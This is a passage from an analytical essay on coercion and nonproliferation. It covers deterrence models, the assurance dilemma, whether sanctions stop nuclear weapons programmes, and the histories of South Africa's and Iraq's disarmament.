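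Rulers can have much less to lose than their countries. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) studies leaders who know more about a war than the public that can remove them. The public cannot tell whether the war was a reasonable choice, so it judges the leader by the result. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to fight on, which Downs and Rocke call gambling for resurrection. Suppose the country would lose 10 points by making peace, while fighting on offers a 10% chance of gaining 20 and a 90% chance of losing 30. Fighting on would lose the country 25 points on average. But a leader who will be removed after either peace or defeat is better off fighting on, because only victory would keep him in office.

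A ruler who expects a coup might gamble on a weapons programme in the same way, although Downs and Rocke did not model that case. Sanctions that impoverish his people would hardly affect his decision. A promise that he will survive if he complies might change it, but foreign governments cannot make that promise if the danger comes from his own army. They may then have to rely on denying him the weapon.

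A state that does not believe in the shared danger sees a prisoner's dilemma where the others see a stag hunt. If the isolated state came to believe that success carried a 20% chance of losing 10 points, success would be worth 4 to it instead of 6, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it would again fall from 75% to 50%. Persuasion is attractive because a state that fears the technology has its own reason to hold back. But a holdout may suspect that the powers are exaggerating the danger to keep the technology for themselves, especially if those powers already have it.

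### The assurance dilemma

Powerful states have a poor record of getting their way with threats. According to figures Pauly (2025) collected in *The Art of Coercion*, American threats have succeeded 18% to 31% of the time, depending on the count, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded 36% of the time. These rates may understate the power of threats, because the states that fear them most may give in before anyone makes one. Even so, the record is hard to explain if a threat only needs to be credible and severe to work.

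Pauly attributes this to what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a government takes to make its threat credible also make its coercive assurance less credible. Suppose a government moves an army to the border of the integrated state in the earlier example. The state now sees a 65% chance of being attacked if it defies the government, up from 50%, but also a 60% chance of being attacked if it complies, up from 25%. Before the army moved, a 40% chance of punishment was enough to deter the state, so the 50% threat would have worked. Deterring it now takes a 68% chance, so the 65% threat fails.

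A target has several reasons to fear punishment after it complies. The coercer may be using diplomacy as cover for an attack, as Japan did when it kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. It may also want to make an example of the target. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release.

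Even a sincere government may make several demands and use the same punishment to enforce them all. A state that gives way on one issue can then still be punished over another. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue in return for five detained Americans. Iran released them, and the money went to a fund in Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States got Qatar to freeze the money again.

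A government may also lose control of its allies or its own legislature. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of the British garrison at Fort William Henry and promised it a safe retreat. His Native American allies had not agreed to those terms, which deprived them of the plunder they had come for. Some attacked the retreating column. In 2017 the US Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, which made it harder for any president to promise relief.

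A state that complies may reveal something that makes the coercer angrier. If it admits to a secret weapons programme, for example, its enemies may conclude that it is hiding more. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of nuclear programmes whom Pauly cites, calls this the cheater's dilemma.

Pauly suggests remedies for the last three problems. The coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, so a partial concession brings partial relief. It can buy off or sideline anyone who might spoil the deal. It can also show the target how much it already knows, so a confession reveals little new, as American and British officials did with Libya before its 2003 agreement to disarm. Each step takes some political effort, and a government that planned to attack anyway would be less likely to make that effort.

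The evidence comes mainly from detailed histories of four nuclear programmes, in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Pauly finds that concessions tended to follow stronger assurances more closely than stronger threats. Iran is a partial exception, because it scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly responds that a target will accept a weaker assurance when the punishment is worse, which is consistent with the condition above. This makes the theory harder to test, because both a concession after weak assurances and a refusal after strong threats can fit it.

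Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains the failures differently. A weak state that gives in to a strong one may get a reputation for giving in, which invites further demands. The strong state can make up for this with a side payment or a smaller demand, but Sechser argues that its military strength can leave it unsure how much to offer. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, he points out that asking for less also reduces the risk of war, though the strong state then gains less if the threat works.

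Pauly objects that a side payment does not remove the suspicion that punishment will come anyway. The integrated state in the earlier example expects punishment half the time even if it complies. A payment of 4 points in every case would raise the value of complying from 6 back to 10. If the state expects the payment only when it escapes punishment, the payment has to be 8 points to have the same effect. A state that distrusts the coercer's promise to stop will probably also distrust its promise to pay.

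Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro also conclude in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power strengthens threats but weakens assurances. They argue that a powerful state has to build a reputation for restraint. They tested the theory by asking a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. According to Pauly, the result shows that a reputation for breaking bargains can weaken later assurances. This is useful evidence about how people judge promises, but the rulers of a weak state facing the United States may judge them differently.

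Great powers can threaten a holdout with more together than any of them could alone, but more governments then have to keep their side of any deal. Pauly's analysis suggests that who joins the coalition matters as much as how many do. A member that wants more from the holdout than the others do may punish it even after a deal. A member that wants less makes the deal more believable, because it can keep trading with the holdout even if another member breaks its word. The holdout's friends may therefore be useful members of a coalition against it.

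### Groups without a territory

An armed group may be hard to find, but it depends on people who raise money, supply equipment and give shelter, and on governments that allow them to do so. Many of these backers are less committed than the fighters and easier to find. Trager and Zagorcheva had already made this argument when President George W. Bush said in 2006 that terrorists could not be deterred because they "have no borders to protect, or capital to defend". Trager and Zagorcheva call this objection the return address problem.

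Threats also work better early in a plot. The planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 took about five years. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 points to a financier. At the start, when the chance of success is 5%, backing the plot is worth 5 points on average, so a 10% chance of a 60-point punishment, an average loss of 6 points, is enough to deter him. Just before the attack, when the chance of success is 90%, the plot is worth 90 points on average and the same threat is far too small. Plots are harder to detect in their early stages, but the punishment does not have to be as certain or as severe.

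Some groups care more about a local cause than about a distant enemy, and a government can threaten that cause. The United States and the Philippines accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, and could then threaten to withdraw those concessions if the group worked with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva think such a group might provide intelligence on al-Qaida's members. Attacking every group at once would give them all a reason to work together.

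Limited bargains are possible even with groups that keep fighting. Israel tried to break the Lebanese movement Hezbollah by force in 1996 and failed. The United States brokered an agreement that year in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged in 2005 that the agreement had generally limited the conflict, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in the summer of 2006.

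Denial can deter attackers even when nobody can find them. Stronger cockpit doors and guarded embassies make an attack less likely to succeed, and therefore less attractive. In 1998 al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, partly because they were less well protected than those in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the better-protected embassies had pushed the attackers towards less valuable targets, in reply to analysts who concluded that defences only move an attack elsewhere. With a dangerous technology, denial may be even more effective if a group cannot build the technology itself, because the group must then get it from a state or a company, which can be found.

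Trager and Zagorcheva accept that nobody can deter a group that will run any risk for its cause and whose aims are exactly opposed to those of the deterring state. In that case, no outcome is better for both sides than each harming the other as much as it can. They thought that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaida fit this description. Such a group may go quiet while it prepares a larger attack, so a lull is poor evidence that threats are working.

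A government facing several violent groups may not have the resources to punish them all. It can instead threaten to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to be a little less violent than the others. The same approach might help great powers that face several holdouts, provided they can agree on which is the worst.

### Are such actors irrational?

Doubts about deterring rogue states and terrorists grew after the 2001 attacks. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that people willing to fly aircraft into buildings were "not going to be deterred by anything". But Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, found that 21 of 22 strategy documents from the Bush years still named deterrence as part of American policy. In 2006 the administration rejected a proposal to destroy a North Korean missile at its launch site, and some officials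 said they expected deterrence to work.

Knopf concludes that the administration was too sceptical about deterring rogue states. He adds that its talk of overthrowing their governments undercut deterrence, because a ruler who expects to be overthrown anyway has little reason to comply. Pauly recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a senior American official was asked what Iran should learn from the war and replied, "Take a number." The official was threatening Iran without suggesting that it could do anything to stay safe.

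Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, offers a definition of a rogue state that does not make it irrational. A rogue is more determined to prevail than an ordinary state and therefore willing to run a greater risk. Powell calls the largest risk a state would run its resolve. If prevailing is worth w, backing down costs s and a nuclear disaster costs d, its resolve is:

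R = (w + s)/(w + d)

This is the same fraction as in the deterrence condition, with K = −s and L = −d. In the earlier example, the isolated state's resolve is 75% and the integrated state's is 20%. Both make the same calculation, but the isolated state accepts more risk because it has less to lose.

A small nuclear state would be impossible to deter only if it preferred overwhelming American retaliation to backing down in a dispute. Powell finds little evidence that any state has this preference.

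Armed groups often weigh costs and benefits too, even if they do it badly. According to *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), al-Qaida attacked the United States in 2001 partly because weak responses to earlier attacks had led it to expect another weak response. When the United States instead destroyed the group's sanctuary in Afghanistan, one of its leading theorists, Abu al-Walid al-Masri, denounced Osama bin Laden as a "catastrophic leader" for starting a war the group would lose. This suggests that a clearer threat might have helped deter the attack, but al-Masri was only one member of the group, and he was judging the costs afterwards.

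The record of nuclear coercion also suggests that rogue states respond to threats. Pauly lists 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes with threats of sanctions or force and finds that 15 won at least a partial concession, including five of the eight against Iraq, Iran, Libya or North Korea. The measure is generous because it includes concessions that were small or later reversed, but governments that ignored threats would not have made even those concessions.

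Threats become much less useful once such a state has nuclear weapons. Powell models a crisis as an auction in which two states bid risk instead of money. Each lets the chance of nuclear war rise until one finds it too high and backs down. If both know which of them has more resolve, the less resolved one gives way at the start. A crisis is most dangerous when they are unsure who has more resolve, because each may expect the other to give way. *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram, 2024) found more broadly that states with more resolve take greater risks in such contests and do better.

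When a small state's government faces being overthrown, it will usually have more resolve than the great power that wants to overthrow it. Powell therefore expects even a few nuclear weapons to protect such a government. Missile defences make the great power bolder by reducing the damage it expects, but they also make it less clear which state has more resolve. In his model, improving the defences raises the chance of a nuclear strike on the United States until they are nearly perfect. Great powers therefore have far better options against a holdout before it has the weapon than afterwards.

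## Do sanctions prevent weapons programmes?

Sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already running. They look more useful if the count includes governments that never started a programme because they feared sanctions. But it is hard to know why a government did not start one, so much of the argument about sanctions is about which cases to count as successes.

### How researchers count success

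The best-known count of successful sanctions is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who examined 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called a case a success if the product was at least 9, so a "somewhat successful result" to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" qualified. By this test, sanctions succeeded in 40 cases, or about one in three.

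Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, set a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of what the other side demanded, after sanctions or the threat of them, and nothing else could explain the concession better. Only five of the 40 successes passed:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
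| The dispute was commercial, not political | 6 |
| The evidence was indeterminate | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Pape also removed 30 of the original 115 cases as duplicates, trade disputes or acts of war, which left five successes in 85 cases, or 6%. He and Hufbauer's team disagreed, for example, about Rhodesia, where Hufbauer and his colleagues credited sanctions with helping to end white rule in 1979. Pape credited the guerrilla war, because the sanctions had done little damage in their first ten years.

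Only one of the five successes Pape accepted concerned nuclear weapons. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium under pressure from the United States and Canada. Pape removed a similar case, Taiwan in 1976, because Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then continued.

Baldwin, a political scientist, explored whether the optimists and pessimists were talking about different things. He had argued earlier that punishing a target for its defiance was already a partial success, a standard that almost any sanctions would meet. Pape wanted to know what sanctions could achieve by themselves, so he gave them no credit when force had decided the outcome. A government that is also threatening force therefore cannot use his count to judge whether sanctions would help. Elliott disputed the count, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do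 Not Work*. In 2019, *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reported an academic consensus that sanctions lead to some meaningful change in about 40% of cases.

A count of successes can also miss one that nobody knows about yet. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1997, but Pape wrote that year that it had lost 48% of its national income to sanctions for over five years without giving in.

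### When a threat is enough

Hufbauer and his colleagues studied almost only sanctions that governments had imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found only five cases in their data that ended at the threat stage. Two of those, South Korea and El Salvador, are also among Pape's five successes.

Game theorists would expect threats to work better than imposed sanctions. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them does best to concede as soon as it believes the threat. The targets that end up under sanctions are mostly those that would rather endure them than concede.

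Governments often keep threats over security secret, so Drezner tested this idea on 195 American disputes about trade, labour standards and environmental rules, in which officials had to make their threats openly. He counted a success when the target made significant concessions and carried them out:

| Subject of the dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
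|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Threats thus brought larger concessions than imposed sanctions in all three kinds of dispute, although the difference for trade barriers could be due to chance. Pape had already objected that trade disputes provide little evidence about more ambitious political goals. Drezner answers that higher stakes would make both threats and imposed sanctions fail more often, but that threats would still work better. This is plausible, but his data cannot show it. He also acknowledges that governments may avoid threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

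The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, introduced in 2009, covers sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed, as well as those they did impose. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used it to test possible influences on success under many different statistical models. Two held up for both threats and imposed sanctions: the involvement of international institutions and severe costs to the target. Pape had found no significant link between economic damage to the target and the success of sanctions, but his data included only five clear successes.

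Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, agree that threats often work but doubt the usual explanation. They tested a model in which the sender (the government making the threat) doesn't know whether its target is weak, meaning it would give in once sanctions began, or tough, meaning it never would. Some weak targets hold out against the threat, hoping the sender will back down.

Suppose 60% of targets are weak, meaning they would give in once sanctioned, and a concession is worth 10 to the sender. Sanctions cost the sender 1 if the target soon gives in and 4 if it never does. In equilibrium, weak targets bluff by defying the threat just often enough that the sender gains no more on average from imposing sanctions than from backing down. Threats then succeed 42% of the time, and imposed sanctions 31%. If sanctions cost the sender twice as much, more weak targets bluff. Threats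 then succeed only 20% of the time, but imposed sanctions succeed 50% of the time because a larger share of sanctioned targets are weak.

Morgan and Kobayashi found that the TIES data supported none of the predictions they tested, including these. They conclude that the two sides seem to take little notice of each other, at least in the way the model assumes. There is good evidence that threats work better than imposed sanctions, but less agreement on why.

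### Programmes that never began

The threat of sanctions can also deter states that nobody has threatened directly. Suppose 20 states would like nuclear weapons. Fear of sanctions deters 15 of them, five start programmes, and sanctions stop one of the five. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20%, although sanctions prevented or stopped 16 of the 20 possible programmes. This is a selection effect, because the states most sensitive to sanctions never appear in the count. Matthew Fuhrmann, who has also studied nuclear sanctions, compares it to judging a speed limit by the number of fines and ignoring the drivers who slowed down.

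The difficulty is that nobody can be sure why the 15 states held back:

| Why the 15 states held back | Programmes that would otherwise have gone ahead | How many sanctions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 feared sanctions | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Five feared sanctions and ten had other reasons | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| All 15 had other reasons | 5 | 1 (20%) |

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tried to settle this by examining which states held back and when. He argues that a threat of American sanctions should deter a state if it depends on the United States and believes the threat. A dependent state is much worse off if it is punished than if it complies, so even a modest chance of punishment should be enough to deter it.

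After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress made its threat of sanctions easier to believe. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off American economic and military aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology without full international safeguards. In 1977 the Glenn Amendment extended the cutoff to countries that traded in plutonium extraction technology or tested a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full inspections a condition of most American nuclear exports. A president who discovered a friendly country's weapons programme could previously do nothing, but now aid would stop unless the president waived the penalties, as presidents later did for Pakistan.

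Miller compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He measured their dependence on the United States by trade, American economic and military aid, and American troops on their soil. From the late 1970s, dependent countries were less likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely explains why fewer countries have sought nuclear weapons over time. It would also explain why the states that still sought them were "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence.

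Miller also compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, which he used again in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*. Once a programme had started, sanctions stopped it in only three of 22 cases, or 14%. Fuhrmann gives these figures in a discussion of the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea since 2002. Miller's theory predicts a low success rate, because a government that expects sanctions and starts a programme anyway has already decided that it can bear them.

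The same reasoning may explain a finding in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Countries with nuclear power stations have not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, once they tried, to get them, even though the stations give them trained scientists and a source of plutonium. Miller suggests that foreign purchases and inspections make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and that a country with power stations has more to lose from sanctions.

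### South Korea and Taiwan

If governments take sanctions into account before starting a weapons programme, imposed sanctions should work only when a government has miscalculated. Miller describes two ways this can happen. A government may think sanctions unlikely, which fits South Korea and Taiwan because they started their programmes before Congress passed its sanctions laws. Or it may expect milder sanctions than it gets, which fits Iraq and Iran because many countries joined in punishing them.

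South Korea began its weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it had reason to doubt American protection. President Nixon had withdrawn a division of American troops in 1971. Verdier describes the American threat over a reactor and the promise to keep troops in South Korea. The United States made both at the same time, so it is hard to say which did more to make South Korea give up the French plant. Even Pape, who counts the case as a success for sanctions, calls the causes "quite unclear".

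Taiwan was even more dependent on the United States. The Nationalist government had fled there from mainland China in 1949, and the US Navy protected it from attack. But *Proliferation Among Friends* (2013) reports that repeated threats to abandon Taiwan, or to cut off its civilian nuclear programme, did not change its determination to get nuclear weapons. American pressure to accept intrusive inspections stopped the work. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist gave the United States information about the programme, Washington made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

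Miller treats Taiwan as evidence that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a running programme. This is compatible with *Proliferation Among Friends* if American leverage worked by getting inspectors in. On this reading, Taiwan's leaders may still have wanted the bomb, but American pressure kept them from refusing the inspections that made it impossible to build one. This one success took more than a decade. This also helps explain why Pape could count the 1976 episode as a failure.

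An adversary of the United States has no American protection to lose and usually little American trade or aid. It also has more reason to worry that a concession would hurt it in later disputes. *The Sanctions Paradox*, an earlier book by Drezner, argues that a target makes smaller concessions when it expects many future disputes. Suppose a state would lose 5 points under sanctions and its weapons programme is worth 4. An ally that expects no further disputes should give up the programme. An adversary that expects to lose another 3 points in later disputes if it concedes should keep the programme, because conceding would mean losing 7 points.

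But threatening to abandon an ally can backfire, because an ally that expects to be abandoned has more reason to want its own bomb. The political scientist Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have continued its weapons programme because it feared abandonment whether or not it complied. It may also have thought it could hide the work. A patron's threat, like an enemy's, therefore needs coercive assurance, in this case that the protection will continue if the ally gives up its programme.

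Andrew Coe, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that rewards should work as well as sanctions if they are generous enough and depend on compliance. He says American benefits failed to stop the French and Pakistani programmes because both countries expected to get the benefits anyway. Miller accepts that rewards can help and thinks a formal alliance might have persuaded Pakistan to stop.

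### Other explanations for the decline

Other changes in the 1970s might also explain why fewer countries sought nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main nuclear suppliers began to coordinate their export controls after India's test. Fuhrmann asks how much of the effect Miller attributes to American laws was due to the treaty. Miller replies that the treaty did not deter enough states by itself, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976. In his statistical results, dependence on the United States and treaty membership each made a country less likely to seek the bomb. But he concedes that the treaty's effect is hard to isolate, because the American laws followed only about six years later.

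Miller says that no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1970s. He doubts that export controls can explain this pattern, because they should have affected all buyers and not only America's friends. His claim depends heavily on what "firmly aligned" means. Brazil and Argentina both belonged to the Rio Pact, the American-led defence treaty, and by Verdier's account both began weapons programmes after 1977. Brazil had cancelled its military aid agreement with the United States in 1977 so that Washington could not use the aid to press it on human rights. This fits Miller's theory, since Brazil then had less to lose. It also shows that a state can reduce its dependence before a dispute begins.

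Countries that depend on the United States often have its protection too, so they have less need for a bomb and might have held back even without the threat of sanctions. The timing is therefore important to Miller's case. The United States also protected its allies before the late 1970s, yet South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes and France built a bomb. If protection alone explained restraint, the link between dependence and restraint should not have strengthened when the sanctions laws came in. This is a good reply if American protection was about as reliable in both periods, which is difficult to measure.

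The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that American policy was consistent enough to have such an effect. The United States made exceptions for India and Pakistan, and it struggled in the 1970s to stop its European allies from selling nuclear technology. Miller, however, finds no clear case after 1980 in which a European government sponsored a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology. Before then, European allies had exported such technology to seven countries, including Iraq, Pakistan and Taiwan. The suppliers' group and American pressure could both have contributed to the change.

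There are also few cases. One more success among the 22 sanctions episodes would have raised the success rate from 14% to 18%. Macdonald's main concern is that Miller mostly infers what governments thought from what they did. A government that gave up its programme may have done so for domestic reasons, and one that kept going may have believed the threat and defied it anyway. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside those governments would help, but much of it remains secret or is in languages he does not read.

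The dates, the countries that held back and the two detailed cases all provide evidence of deterrence, and on balance that evidence is stronger than the 14% success rate suggests. But it does not show how many programmes sanctions prevented, because that depends on what each government would have done without them.

### Trade with third countries and costs to the sender

Sanctions hurt less when the target can buy from someone else. Researchers call a country that helps a target withstand sanctions a "black knight". Suppose sanctions would do 10 points of harm to a state, and its weapons programme is worth 6 points to it. The state should give in. If another country replaces 60% of the lost trade, the harm falls to 4 points and the state should keep the programme.

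Bryan Early, a political scientist, distinguishes governments that give a sanctioned state aid, usually for political reasons, from countries whose firms trade with it for profit. The Soviet Union gave Cuba aid, while merchants in Dubai made money by shipping goods on to Iran. Early found that allies of the country imposing sanctions are often among those that profit, because their firms can expect that country to tolerate the trade. A coalition that wants to isolate a state that refuses to cooperate may therefore have to watch its own members as closely as its opponents.

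Governments can also protect themselves from sanctions at home. Pape describes how they ration scarce goods, find substitutes, turn to smugglers and shift the burden to people without power. In Rhodesia, sanctions reduced black people's incomes, while the standard of living rose for white people, who ran the government. Foreign pressure can also make an unpopular government more popular by letting it appeal to national pride.

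Sanctions are also costly for the country that imposes them. Drezner cites an estimate that the United States lost $18 billion a year in exports because of them in the 1990s. The government may also find sanctions hard to lift, which makes its promise to lift them in return for compliance less credible. CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has become unable to offer meaningful relief to countries that abandon nuclear programmes, and cites Iraq, where severe sanctions remained after it had disarmed.

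Pressure on an ally can also weaken the alliance. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) argues that liberal states regard threats and sanctions among themselves as illegitimate. If the United States coerces one of them, that state and others may rely less on the United States. The article applies this to present tensions with South Korea, where American pressure worked in the 1970s. If South Korea came to rely less on the United States, Washington would have less leverage in any later dispute about nuclear weapons.

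## Why did South Africa, Iraq and Libya give up their programmes?

Sanctions have stopped few nuclear programmes that were already running, but South Africa, Iraq and Libya all ended theirs while under sanctions. South Africa took apart six finished bombs. Iraq, after losing a war, secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had left. Libya handed over equipment, most of which it had never got to work. South Africa and Libya had resisted pressure for more than a decade before they gave in, and Iraq disarmed without getting the sanctions lifted.

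### South Africa

South Africa's white minority government feared the Soviet Union and its allies in the region, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. No great power had promised to protect it. According to Pauly, the government planned to reveal a bomb in a crisis, or even test one, to make the United States step in. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," said P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989.

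By 1977 South Africa had dug two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert while pretending to drill for water. It had also built a full-size device with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, dates the planned trial of this device to August 1977 and the planned nuclear test to 1978.

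Soviet satellites photographed the site in July, and on 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter about it. The Soviet Union had found the shafts but, unlike Western governments, had little influence over South Africa. The American ambassador warned of "the most serious consequences" for relations, and France threatened to stop supplying fuel for a nuclear power station. The US secretary of state offered to show the South Africans photographs of the site.

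South Africa cancelled the trial and promised that it was not developing nuclear explosives and would not test any. When an adviser recommended finding out what the South Africans were really doing, Carter wrote in the margin, "no—Assure no test." He was willing to let them save face by lying about their plans. The CIA later judged the episode a success, but South Africa completed its first bomb by the end of 1979 and in 1982 completed its first bomb that an aircraft could drop.

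Pauly argues that the pressure backfired. South African officials concluded that punishment would continue whatever they did about the bomb, because other governments also objected to apartheid, the country's system of racial rule. "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty," said Andre Buys, who later led planning on nuclear strategy at the state arms company. Buys's remark is good evidence of how officials saw their choice, but they had built a device before the crisis and might have gone on to make bombs anyway. The joint pressure stopped a test, which was Carter's immediate aim, but the programme continued.

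President Reagan tried to deal with the bomb separately from apartheid. In 1981 he offered reactor fuel, and South Africa promised not to test a weapon without consulting Washington. But in 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto, which combined demands about apartheid with one that South Africa join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That year an American official told the South African foreign minister that joining the treaty would not be enough to end the broader sanctions.

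An invented example shows why combining the demands made the nuclear one harder to meet. Suppose the government values an end to sanctions at 6 points, the bomb at 2 and minority rule at 10. If it gave up only the bomb, it would lose 2 points and get no sanctions relief. If it gave up both, it would lose 12 points and gain 6. But a government that had already decided to end minority rule would lose only 2 more points by giving up the bomb, and would gain 6.

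In September 1985, when foreign banks were calling in their loans, senior ministers reviewed the nuclear programme and kept their plan for seven bombs. When F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, he told officials that he would introduce full democracy and dismantle the weapons. They had almost finished the work by June 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July, and the United States lifted the 1986 sanctions the same day. De Klerk did not reveal until 1993 that South Africa had built six bombs. His officials had feared that the country would be treated like Iraq if it confessed. Inspectors were destroying equipment there.

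Historians also point to South Africa's improved security. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that about 50,000 Cuban troops would withdraw. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* cites this agreement and adds that de Klerk had never seen much use for nuclear weapons in South Africa's border wars. NTI, a research group on nuclear threats, also lists the dissolution of the Soviet Union. But that happened in December 1991, after South Africa had dismantled the bombs, so only the earlier easing of the Cold War could have influenced the decision.

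Babbage, in *White Elephants*, questions the government's explanation that the threat had disappeared, partly because South Africa built another warhead in 1989, after the agreement on Angola. Sanctions do not easily explain the timing either. De Klerk told his cabinet in December 1989 that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, though he did not want it to. Pauly adds that white leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the bombs. They probably would not have admitted this motive publicly, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered.

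The most likely explanation combines these causes. Peace in Angola made the bombs less useful, the government wanted relief from sanctions, and its decision to end apartheid made that relief available. The government's aims had changed, as Pauly accepts, while outside powers had not improved their offer.

### Iraq disarms but cannot prove it

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council passed a resolution requiring Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The ceasefire depended on compliance, so refusal risked another war. The Council would lift its sanctions on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. Saddam Hussein had ordered his scientists to resume enriching uranium, but he changed his mind after the resolution passed.

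Saddam Hussein had most of Iraq's undeclared weapons destroyed in secret, together with the records. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to include only what the inspectors already knew. Iraqi leaders expected the inspections to be short and feared that a full confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. At one uranium enrichment laboratory, workers stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and put up a replica free of detectable traces of enriched uranium. This concealment also destroyed evidence that could have shown Iraq had disarmed.

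Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq assumed he would reveal everything, so it moved boxes of documents to a chicken farm he owned and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean, but at the time the documents made it look as if Iraq told the truth only when caught. In November 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that inspectors could prove Iraq had made 200 biological bombs, and that Iraq now had to prove it had destroyed them.

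Saddam had already begun to doubt that disarming would help him. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and the Americans had given him nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread". In 1994 he moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but the Security Council kept the sanctions in place.

*Containing Iraq* (Lopez and Cortright, 2004) reports that the United States refused to lift sanctions even partially in return for partial compliance. When Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories, Russia and France proposed that the UN Security Council note this in a statement, but the United States and Britain blocked it.

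In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and she called for a new government in Iraq. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's overthrow official American policy. Saddam had nothing to gain from sanctions relief that would come only after his removal. In the deterrence model discussed earlier, a threat cannot work if the target is certain to be punished even when it complies.

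Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

American officials had grounds for distrusting Saddam Hussein. After the 2003 invasion, Charles Duelfer led the Iraq Survey Group's search for weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's 2004 report, concludes that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" but that Saddam wanted to rebuild it after sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The investigators found no written plan and relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution and had reason to shift the blame. According to The Independent's summary of the report, Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme "progressively decayed" after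 1991.

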